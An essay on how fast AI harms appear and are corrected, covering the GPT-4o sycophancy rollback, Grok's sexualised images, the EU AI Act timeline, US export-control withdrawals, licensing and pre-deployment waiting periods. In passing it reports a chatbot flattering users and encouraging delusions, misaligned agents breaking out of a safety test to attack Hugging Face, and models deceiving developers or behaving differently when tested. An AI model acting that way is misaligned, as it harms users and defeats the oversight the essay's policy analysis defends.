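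Many people still used the faulty version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Each of them used it on at least one day a week, so it averaged at least 71 million users a day. Over four days, that makes about 290 million user-days, minus those of people who had chosen another model. Most people probably got nothing worse than too much praise. But if one user-day in 100,000 led to a serious mistake, such as stopping a necessary medicine, there would have been nearly 3,000 cases.

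OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let testers' impressions block a launch even when the numbers look good. It had expected the update to be fairly subtle, and concluded that no launch is really small. That weakens the case for frequent small releases, because an update can add little capability and still change how a model behaves toward people.

### The Grok images

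Grok's harmful images came long after the feature that made them possible. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's findings on the case, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), date image editing by Grok's public account on X to around April 2025. A new model in July kept people's faces closer to the original photograph. Just before Christmas, xAI added a button that took users from a picture on X to Grok's editing tools.

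Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that interest surged after December 31, when Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Users asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and its account posted the results publicly. Grok produced more than 4.4 million images of all kinds in nine days, 14 times as many as in the previous nine.

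Conger and colleagues had AI models classify 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand and estimated that at least 41 percent of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, included sexualised images of men and children in its count and estimated that they and those of women made up 65 percent of the total, or just over three million in eleven days. Its random sample of 20,000 images included 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000. By comparison, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023.

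X and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that they began investigating on December 28, three days before the surge. On January 8, X let only paying users create images through Grok's account, which greatly reduced the number of images. On January 14, it blocked all users from having the account edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothes, as Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported. At first, people could still make sexual images privately in Grok's app and on its website.

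| | GPT-4o update | Grok images |
|---|---|---|
| Feature or update released | April 24–25, 2025 | Around April 2025 |
| Company notices the harm | April 27 | December 28 |
| Partial fix | Late on April 27 | January 8, 2026 |
| Fuller fix | Rollback complete on April 29 | Block on X on January 14 |
| Days from noticing to fuller fix | 2 | 17 |

The surge added an average of about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. If X had imposed its January 8 limit when it first learned of the problem, it would probably have prevented most of the images.

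Slow detection doesn't explain this delay. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites reporting, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service, but none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok. In lawsuits filed on November 23, 2026, Oregon and Virginia make the more serious allegation that the companies deliberately removed standard safeguards to attract users, according to *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (The Record, 2026). The companies told the Canadian regulator that they take all reasonable steps to prevent such images and that users bear the main responsibility for what they generate.

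Regulators responded quickly. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened a case on January 12, and California and Canada opened theirs within three days. On January 16, California also demanded that xAI immediately stop the creation of sexualised images of children, as Axios' *California orders Musk's xAI to stop allowing fake sexualized images of minors* (2026) reported. X's block came two days after Ofcom opened its case, so pressure from regulators may have helped prompt it.

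Their conclusions have taken much longer. In June, the Canadian commissioner found that the companies had used people's images without valid consent and had not done enough to stop the abuse. They had added safeguards by then, but had not shown that these fully solved the problem. Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert. In October, Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records no provisional finding against the company, which could face a fine of up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. The European Commission had also not reached a decision by early December.

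### Harms that take months to appear

Emotional dependence on a chatbot is much harder to see than the problem with Grok, which was obvious to anyone who looked at its account. People who rely on a chatbot for company may use it more and rate it highly, so the harm can look like success in the developer's statistics. OpenAI acknowledged in May 2025 that its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of its pre-launch checks.

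Even rare harms can do more damage in total when they take longer to find and fix. If a fault harms one user in a million each day, a service with 500 million daily users has 500 cases a day. That makes 2,500 cases if the company fixes the fault in five days, but 365,000 if it takes two years.

Complaints alone can't settle whether a chatbot makes people lonely. Some users would have become lonelier anyway, and lonely people may be more likely to use one. Researchers need to compare users with similar people who don't use it. Suppose 2 percent of people become seriously isolated over six months without a chatbot, and 3 percent with one. Among 500 million users, the difference would be 5 million people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, by the usual statistical standard, a trial would need

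7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 3,800

people in each group. At the rate OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the company would have changed the model two or three times before the six months were over.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, ran a shorter trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. In it, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks, with randomly assigned voices and kinds of conversation. Those who used it more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it beyond a daily minimum, and there was no group without it, so the trial doesn't establish whether heavy use caused the loneliness.

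Lawsuits are another slow source of evidence. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT's launch, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built leading protections for different age groups. A court can examine in detail what happened to particular people, but individual cases don't show how common such harm is or how many users would have suffered it without ChatGPT.

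Users' attachment to a model can also make it harder to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company brought the old model back for paying subscribers within days.

### What correction cannot do

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep the faulty version, even if the developer publishes a corrected one. For this reason, OpenAI says that a decision to share weights should account for how a malicious user might modify the model. Even withdrawing a closed model removes a dangerous ability from public use only until an open-weight model catches up, which takes a few months.

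Changing a model also doesn't undo what people have already done with it. According to the Record's account of the state lawsuits, almost 30 percent of the images of children that the Center for Countering Digital Hate found were still available on X a week or more after someone flagged them. Even after X deletes an image, other people may still have copies.

The same limit matters most for serious attacks. If someone used a model to help cause a pandemic, the developer could block similar requests afterwards, but that would not help the people already ill. Gradual exposure is also a poor way to prepare for such an attack, since even a weak version could kill many people. Narayanan thought the world was doing well on cybersecurity but terribly on pandemics.

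Cotra asked what should happen if a trial unexpectedly found that AI could already guide high-school students through making smallpox. Narayanan preferred tightening controls on the necessary materials over pausing AI development, but could see a case for some form of pause if the evidence were strong enough and open models were not yet competitive with the best closed ones.

Someone has to look for harm before it can be corrected. Journalists could count the images that Grok posted publicly, but xAI told the Canadian regulator that it had no reliable way to estimate how many harmful deepfakes people had made with its separate app and website. Some new laws require large developers to report serious incidents, but a company can report only the incidents it has found.

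## How long rules take, and when they apply

Laws that make developers report AI incidents are only now coming into force, because rules usually take much longer to arrive than the products they govern. The European Union gained the power to enforce rules on general-purpose models five years and three months after it first proposed an AI law. That is more than twice as long as any of the six capabilities described earlier took to go from demonstration to mass use. Yet in June 2026 the US government, without passing a new law, forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and users had them back 19 days later.

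### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that a new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). In one of his examples, a government in 1908 could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but it could not have foreseen the air pollution.

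Legal scholars such as Gary Marchant describe a related difficulty, the *pacing problem*. Technology is speeding up while legislatures are often deadlocked and agencies and courts work slowly. As a result, outdated rules stay in force and some new problems get no oversight. A parliament that could pass a law in a week would solve the pacing problem but not Collingridge's, because in 2021 it still wouldn't have known what rules chatbots needed.

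Both ideas have critics. Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, points out that most new technology requires little change in the law, since murder is illegal whatever the weapon. Courts can also fill gaps. In 1955 an English court had to decide when and where a contract accepted by telex took effect. The law had one rule for telephone calls and another for letters, and the court applied the telephone rule without new legislation. Some of the gaps AI creates are harder to fill. Hacking laws generally punish people who break in deliberately, and it is less clear how they apply when a company's AI agents break into a system without any employee intending it.

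*Social Control of Technological Risks* answers Collingridge with cases where societies controlled a technology well despite knowing little about its risks. Nuclear plants and airliners can fail in ways too complicated to predict, but a fairly small number of skilled organisations run them, engineers can build in several layers of protection, and almost nobody opposes strict safety rules. In the 1970s, biologists paused early gene-splicing research while they assessed the danger.

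The same article lists AI among the technologies that are hard to control because they are loosely defined. A rule aimed at "AI" can easily cover harmless programs and miss dangerous ones. Few organisations can train a frontier model, so training is relatively easy to supervise, but more than a billion people use these models, which makes their use harder to supervise.

### How ChatGPT changed the AI Act

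The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by how risky their uses were. That worked for a program with one use, such as ranking job applicants. A chatbot can rank job applicants, write malicious software and help with homework, so no single category fits it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an official timeline, lists a chapter on general-purpose models among the changes that Parliament and national governments made to the proposal.

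| Date | EU AI Act | AI releases around that time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the law | GPT-3, for outside developers, the previous June |
| December 2022 | National governments agree their position | ChatGPT, six days earlier |
| June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position | GPT-4, in March |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the text | Google's Gemini, the same week |
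| August 2024 | Law enters into force | o1-preview, in September |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | GPT-5, the same month |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | Muse, five weeks later |
| December 2027 | Postponed duties begin for uses such as hiring and policing | – |
| August 2028 | Postponed duties begin for AI in products such as medical devices | – |

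General-purpose AI was a side issue in the law until ChatGPT's launch led lawmakers to give it its own chapter. The governments' position already contained some provisions on it, negotiated before the launch. Six months later, Parliament's version added specific duties for the large models behind chatbots. The final law requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents.

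Negotiation accounted for about half of the delay. Negotiators agreed on the text about 32 months after the proposal, and the enforcement powers began about 32 months after that. Companies needed the extra time to prepare, and the Commission needed it to hire staff and write guidance. Between the agreement and the start of enforcement, ChatGPT went from about 100 million weekly users to a billion.

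Other parts of the Act will take longer still. The National Law Review reports that an amendment moved the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. According to Cooley, a law firm, the amendment took effect on July 27, six days before the original deadline. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* attributes the delay to the technical standards companies would need, which were not ready. The Commission had proposed the amendment only eight months earlier, so the EU can legislate fairly quickly when it wants to postpone one of its own deadlines.

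Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU postponed the problem instead of fixing it. The delay does the least damage where AI spreads slowly, as in courts and hospitals. But at METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that models can handle would grow about 22-fold during the 16-month delay (2^(16 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 22). Some of the first hiring tools to face the rules may be agents that interview applicants, rather than programs that score their CVs.

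The same amendment added prohibitions and gave the Commission's AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The negotiators' deal included a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. The deal became law about seven months after the surge of Grok images. In this case lawmakers knew enough to act, because the harm was public and easy to describe.

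### What starts a duty

A rule can start to apply when a company trains a model, uses it internally, releases it or discovers that something has gone wrong. Some duties recur every year.

| What starts the duty | Where | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | EU | Notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold |
| Internal use | California | Send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months |
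| Release | California | Publish a report on a new frontier model no later than its release |
| Incident | EU | Report without undue delay; the voluntary Code of Practice allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Incident | California | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Incident | New York | Report within 72 hours |
| The calendar | Illinois | Have an independent audit every year from 2028 |

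California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes it as a way out of the evidence dilemma. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, officials check the claims, and the results inform later laws. New York and Illinois have copied much of this approach. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

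A short reporting deadline helps less than it seems to, because the clock starts when the company discovers the incident:

time until officials know = time to discover + time allowed for reporting

Anthropic discovered its January 2026 incident in August, about seven months later. New York's deadline would have allowed another three days, and California's another 15. Better monitoring could have shortened the delay by months, compared with the 12-day difference between the two deadlines.

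Most of the incidents that a company must report under SB 53 involve death, injury or a catastrophe, although the law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A break-in that injures nobody, like the one at Hugging Face, could fall outside the law's definition of a reportable incident, even though lawmakers could learn a great deal from such near misses.

Triggers based on computing power are easy to apply but go out of date. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's threshold is ten times higher. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that such rules depend on developers improving models mainly by enlarging the first phase of training. Reasoning models also improve by doing more computation for each answer, which the training total does not include.

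More efficient training causes another problem. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability halves every nine months, the rate that Pilz and colleagues cite for image recognition. An ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would then take a tenth of that after

9 × log₂(10) ≈ 30 months

and a model could have the same dangerous ability while falling well below the threshold. The EU law allows for this. The Commission can change the threshold, or designate a model that has not reached it.

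### When a test goes wrong

The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's break-ins raised the question of whether the AI Act applies to a test that was supposed to stay inside a laboratory but escaped. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. An escaped test fits neither category well.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported in October that the EU was looking into both companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the companies had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies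 monitor the use of their models. One security question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

Lawyers told reporters that the research exemption puts testing out of the Act's reach. But *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Formal investigations might open in December or slip to January, and could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales. On December 6 the Commission was still officially assessing the companies' replies.

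Under the lawyers' reading, the exemption would oddly be strongest for the research prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to sell it. But the Commission's reading would leave universities and small companies unsure which experiments were exempt. Lawmakers could settle the matter by applying the rules to any test in which a highly capable model might reach other people's systems.

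The case also shows that a regulator with the power to act may not act quickly. OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21, and the Commission's enforcement powers began 12 days later. If an investigation opens in January, almost six months will have passed since the disclosure.

### Nineteen days in June

American federal policy has relied on presidential orders, which can be made and undone quickly. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on very large training runs. Donald Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later, on the first day of his second term.

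In June 2026 Trump signed an order that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order created no licensing requirement. Thirty days is close to the 20 business days that the EU's Code treats as adequate for most evaluations, but the American figure is a maximum.

The government soon used a much stronger power, export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. On June 12 the Commerce Department invoked them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, regardless of the order's wording.

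Officials could act within days because Congress had already done the slow work of passing a law. It passed the main export-control statute in 2018, before GPT-2 existed. Lawmakers did not foresee ChatGPT, but they gave officials wide discretion to decide which technologies to control, including the power to stop ChatGPT's successors.

That discretion makes it hard for anyone else to check how officials use it. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. A company that doesn't know what officials look for can't prepare for their tests, and the public can't tell a sound safety decision from a favour to a competitor. The EU's slower procedure at least gives a company written questions and a chance to answer them before it faces a penalty.

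### Rules that need less foresight

Collingridge thought some control was still possible. Genus and Stirling stress a neglected part of his book, its advice to choose technologies and policies that people can correct cheaply when they turn out to be wrong. He wanted governments to keep several options open, take small steps and keep looking for mistakes. He considered large projects with long lead times and specialised infrastructure the worst choice, because abandoning one wastes so much money. Genus and Stirling note that he didn't explain who should decide, or how ordinary people could get a say.

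A standing power to withdraw a model fits this advice. Lawmakers would have to specify who may act, on what evidence, and how a company can appeal, but they would not have to predict which ability will prove dangerous. An emergency order could lapse after 30 days unless a court or an independent panel renewed it. The whole June episode would have fit within that period. The power works only on models that a company still controls, and it gets harder to use as hospitals and businesses depend more on a model.

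Lawmakers could also tie duties to what a model can do. That would deal with Caputo's objection, but a company has to test a model before anyone knows whether it meets the threshold. The practical answer is to use computing power as an easy first filter and then test the models it selects. A model from a small developer might still escape notice, so the regulator needs the power to add individual models by name, as the Commission can.

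Audits go out of date more slowly than tests of a particular model, because an auditor can check whether the company follows its safety plan, keeps its records and acts on alarms without having to predict the next dangerous ability. But a company may release several models between annual audits, and a plan can be weak even if the company follows it.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* proposes that governments define which systems are too risky to build and require safety guarantees before training starts. The incidents of 2026 strengthen the case for starting that early. But people know least about a model before training, when there is nothing to test. Early rules are therefore more workable if they cover things officials can inspect, such as security and the isolation of training systems, than if they require a forecast of the model's capabilities.

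### Certifying models like aircraft

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported disclosure laws in 2025 because it was too early to know what binding rules should say. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough to go further. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. Models above a computing threshold would need outside tests for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. An agency, or private firms it supervises, would run the tests. The government could block or reverse a release.

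Aviation law has two features that AI law mostly lacks. A prototype needs an experimental certificate before it can fly, so the rules cover test flights as well as finished products. The FAA can also ground an aircraft it has already approved.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how important the second power is. The FAA reviewed the plane for about five years, leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own staff, and approved it in 2017 as a variant of an older one. Software that Boeing had added could force the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and two crashes less than five months apart killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the plane three days after the second crash. The 157 people killed in that crash would have lived if the FAA had grounded the plane after the first. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update had also looked minor, so a licensing system that approves small updates with little review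 would miss some serious faults.

The comparison with aircraft is weakest on testing. Engineers know how metal fatigues and can load a wing until it breaks. AI testers have no equally reliable way to find out whether a model is hiding something, and a model, unlike an aircraft, can behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. A licence based on unreliable tests could give the public more confidence in a model than the evidence supports.

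Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues more broadly against writing special rules for new technologies. Regulators can't gather the detailed, changing knowledge that good rules need. Large companies have the most to gain from shaping the rules, and tend to get ones that keep out smaller rivals. Agencies then find the rules too laborious to update. Dickinson would rely mainly on general law, such as liability for fraud and injury, which courts can apply to new technologies as they appear.

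The point about large companies deserves some weight, since a leading developer wrote the aviation proposal and could afford the tests more easily than a startup. Amodei would limit the blocking power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. Liability also has a serious gap, because it works through compensation after the harm and no company could pay for a pandemic.

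Licensing would also create queues. An agency with five teams, each able to examine one model a month, could decide on 60 models a year. If companies submitted 90 in the first year, 30 would still be waiting at the end of it, and the last of them would wait another six months. In that time, an open-weight model from another country could well match the last model in the queue. Security teams would also wait longer for the tools they need to find flaws.

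A company facing that queue might keep its best model in-house and use it for research, which would not require a release licence. Licensing could then shift risk to the stage that outsiders see least. The FAA avoids this problem because its rules apply from the first test flight.

Collingridge preferred decisions that people can reverse, which suggests a narrower licence for highly capable open-weight models. A government with standing powers can have a closed model withdrawn within days. It can't withdraw weights once they are published, so approval before release is more useful for these models. But a licence binds only the developers within a government's reach, and the best open-weight models now come from China.

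## Deliberate delays and what they buy

AI companies have sometimes slowed down without any law requiring it. OpenAI took nearly nine months to release all of GPT-2, and Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. The value of such a delay depends on what the company, its testers and its rivals do in the meantime.

| Kind of delay | Interval it lengthens | What carries on |
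|---|---|---|
| Staged release | From announcement to full release | The developer's own use of the model; rivals' attempts to copy it |
| Restricted access for defenders | From defenders' first use to everyone's | The same |
| Waiting period | From the end of training to internal use | Research with the previous model |
| Later training | From one model to the next | Research, and releases of models that already exist |

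### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, because it was worried about misuse such as fake news. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August, according to OpenAI's account, quoted in *Staged release*. The full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out in November. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases left time to study risks and benefits as the models grew.

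OpenAI and its partners did use the time. Synced (2019) reports they learned that people found GPT-2's writing convincing, that others could adapt the model for misuse, and that its text was hard to detect. OpenAI also saw no strong evidence of actual misuse and concluded that the field needed standards for studying bias.

Detection research gained the most from the staged release. In May OpenAI also published sample texts from all four sizes of the model, so researchers could start building detectors for the largest one six months before anyone could download it. OpenAI found that text from larger models was harder to detect, but that training detectors on it made them more accurate.

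The last few months of the delay achieved much less. In August two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. Other developers released even larger models that autumn. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, and explained in *GPT-2* (2019) that it wanted to give developers of more powerful models a complete test case.

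Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work and had to create them if none existed. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had also released a model in stages, applauded the intention but questioned whether it had warranted "all the fanfare".

GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to be much use to criminals, so the absence of misuse doesn't show that the delay worked. Although OpenAI could not recall weights it had published, releasing the model in stages gave it a chance to withhold the next version. In August it said that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, or a partner's findings, could still change its plan for the full model.

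### Mythos Preview for defenders

Anthropic faced a more concrete danger in April 2026, because Claude Mythos Preview could already hack major software. The company gave the model to the partners in Project Glasswing, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

In mid-2026, *Beware delaying public deployment* put the delay at "4 months and counting". The count probably starts in late February, when Anthropic's staff first got the model. Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Fable 5, to the public in June.

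OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and it nearly matched Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. The open-weight GLM-5.3 took about five months to do the same. The five-month gap probably matters more to defenders, because OpenAI can cut off a criminal's access to GPT-5.5, but nobody can do that for a model whose weights are public.

The partners used the time to find thousands of flaws, though repairing flaws takes longer than finding them. A small software company or a hospital outside the programme couldn't use the model to check its own systems, even though attackers might target it first.

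Repairs to shared software protect everyone who installs them, so the hospital benefits when the maintainers of a browser fix a flaw. These repairs don't help with software the hospital commissioned for itself, which no partner has any reason to examine. Anthropic could reduce the unfairness by admitting more organisations in stages, but every new partner is another place where an attacker might steal access.

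### Holding back a model the company still uses

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues against delaying release unless the company also delays development and internal use. Otherwise the company keeps building on a model that outsiders can't examine.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposes preventing this with a rule that no model may help build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days (*Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, 2026). Patel argues that if a company's monitoring can't stop a user from getting help with a biological weapon, it can't be trusted to catch a group of agents corrupting the next model's training data either.

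Patel also expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. Before release, a company has to build safeguards and user interfaces, arrange secure access with cloud companies and deal with legal questions. It can skip most of this if it wants a model only for research.

The rule makes most sense for models that might pursue aims of their own. It makes less sense for preventing misuse. The main worry about Mythos Preview in April was that strangers would successfully use it for hacking, and that danger is much smaller when only vetted staff can use the model. Patel would give companies time to build safeguards before release, and would let public versions refuse to do AI research. Under the rule, Anthropic could not have used Mythos in AI research until Fable had been public for 90 days, in September at the earliest, although its staff had the model in February.

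In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton similarly proposes that companies use only publicly released models for internal research, but admits that this would not slow AI enough by itself.

### Amodei's two essays

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also convinced Amodei that an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet.

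Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models could barely act on their own. Studying them to learn about today's risks would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models do cheat and deceive, so researchers can now learn from them. Amodei believes a slowdown could greatly reduce the risk if it added a year or two before models reached critical abilities and researchers used that time to improve alignment.

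The essay sets out three steps. The first is *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside an AI company with roughly the same access as its employees. They would check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. In the third, the governments of those countries would seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

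Embedded evaluators don't add time, but they can tell outsiders whether a company waited and what it did while waiting. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and had begun working with such evaluators by the time the follow-up essay appeared on November 30.

That essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines a possible law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the pace of AI development. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The aim is to prevent what Amodei calls full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

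Anthropic is trying a shorter delay on its own. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at making future models more capable.

### Why a 60-day wait buys four months

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. ASI is AI that far outperforms people at almost everything.

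Both figures come from a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) bases the model's starting point on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration came from AI. The group infers that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In the model, better AI makes research faster, which produces better AI sooner. Computing power grows along a fixed path, whatever happens to the rest of the industry.

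During a wait, researchers don't go back to working without AI. They carry on with the best model that has already finished its own wait, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. A simplified formula shows why this matters:

time lost per model = length of the wait × (1 − research speed with the old model ÷ research speed with the new one)

Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last one did. A 60-day wait then costs

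60 × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.5) = 20 days

for each new model, as long as the wait ends before the next model is ready. Because the loss recurs with every model, the total can exceed 60 days.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström made a simpler estimate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He calculated that six more generations of Claude, with a 14-day wait for each, would give 84 extra days before AI escapes human control. He deliberately made the generous assumption that all progress stops during each wait. If research instead continued at two thirds of its new speed, as in the example above, the six waits would add only 28 days.

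Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project also modelled Anthropic's measures, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). The table shows those results beside Gould and Bostock's.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
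| 60-day wait | – | – | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | – |

In the figures for the longer wait, Lifland assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A real law would probably cover only larger improvements, so its effect might be smaller.

All these numbers are very uncertain. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) changed the AI Futures model so that AI gets better only slowly at judging whether a result that looks good on a test has real value. With no waiting period, this one change moved the forecast date for AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. That 20-month shift is almost five times as large as the shift caused by the 60-day wait.

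Even so, a 60-day wait would fall short of Amodei's goal of an extra year or two, as Gould and Bostock point out. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, delaying by one year would require a wait of about 174 days. It would probably take longer, since each day of waiting adds 2.6 days of delay in the 14-day case but only 2.1 in the 60-day case.

### Filling the wait with tests

A waiting period can also be useful without slowing AI much if testers use it to find faults before a company relies on the model. Anna Wang designed one mainly for this purpose in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026).

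Under Wang's proposal, a developer would send an auditor a *hash*, a short string calculated from the model's weights, for each version it wanted to use. Changing even one weight would change the hash, so the auditor could later confirm which version the developer had tested without holding a copy. For a fixed number of days, the developer could use that version only for safety testing.

The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Wang expects the need for longer tests to grow because some faults, such as those involving groups of agents or very long tasks, take time to appear. The rule would cover a family of models once any version was substantially more capable than the last model to finish its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named version, for instance to stop another model that was already causing damage.

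Wang would let training continue during the wait. If training had to stop, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and they could save up improvements to their methods and apply them all once the wait ended.

Anthropic's 14-day rule is narrower. It stops a new model from doing capability research but allows other internal uses, so the model could still damage the company's systems on its first day. Neither rule would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were taking a safety test at the time. A longer test period also needs better isolation.

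Fourteen days contain about 10 business days, which miclchen notes is half of what is appropriate for most serious risks under the EU's Code of Practice. METR showed with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that testers can do useful work in that time if they have their tasks ready. Sixty days would be enough for many long agent tasks and some repairs, but not for an eight-month laboratory trial.

Better testing methods can make a short delay more valuable. In OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*, a new model answers messages from earlier conversations, with protections for users' privacy, so staff can see how it would behave with real users. OpenAI reports that this improved its estimates of how often models misbehave and made it harder for models to detect that they were being tested. The simulation can also be run before the model is used internally.

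Britain's AI Security Institute has tried to save time on the tests themselves. Its *Optimal stopping* (2026) introduces a tool that keeps testing where results are still uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. The institute says that tests are getting longer while faster releases leave less time to run them, and that some tests now use hundreds of millions of tokens.

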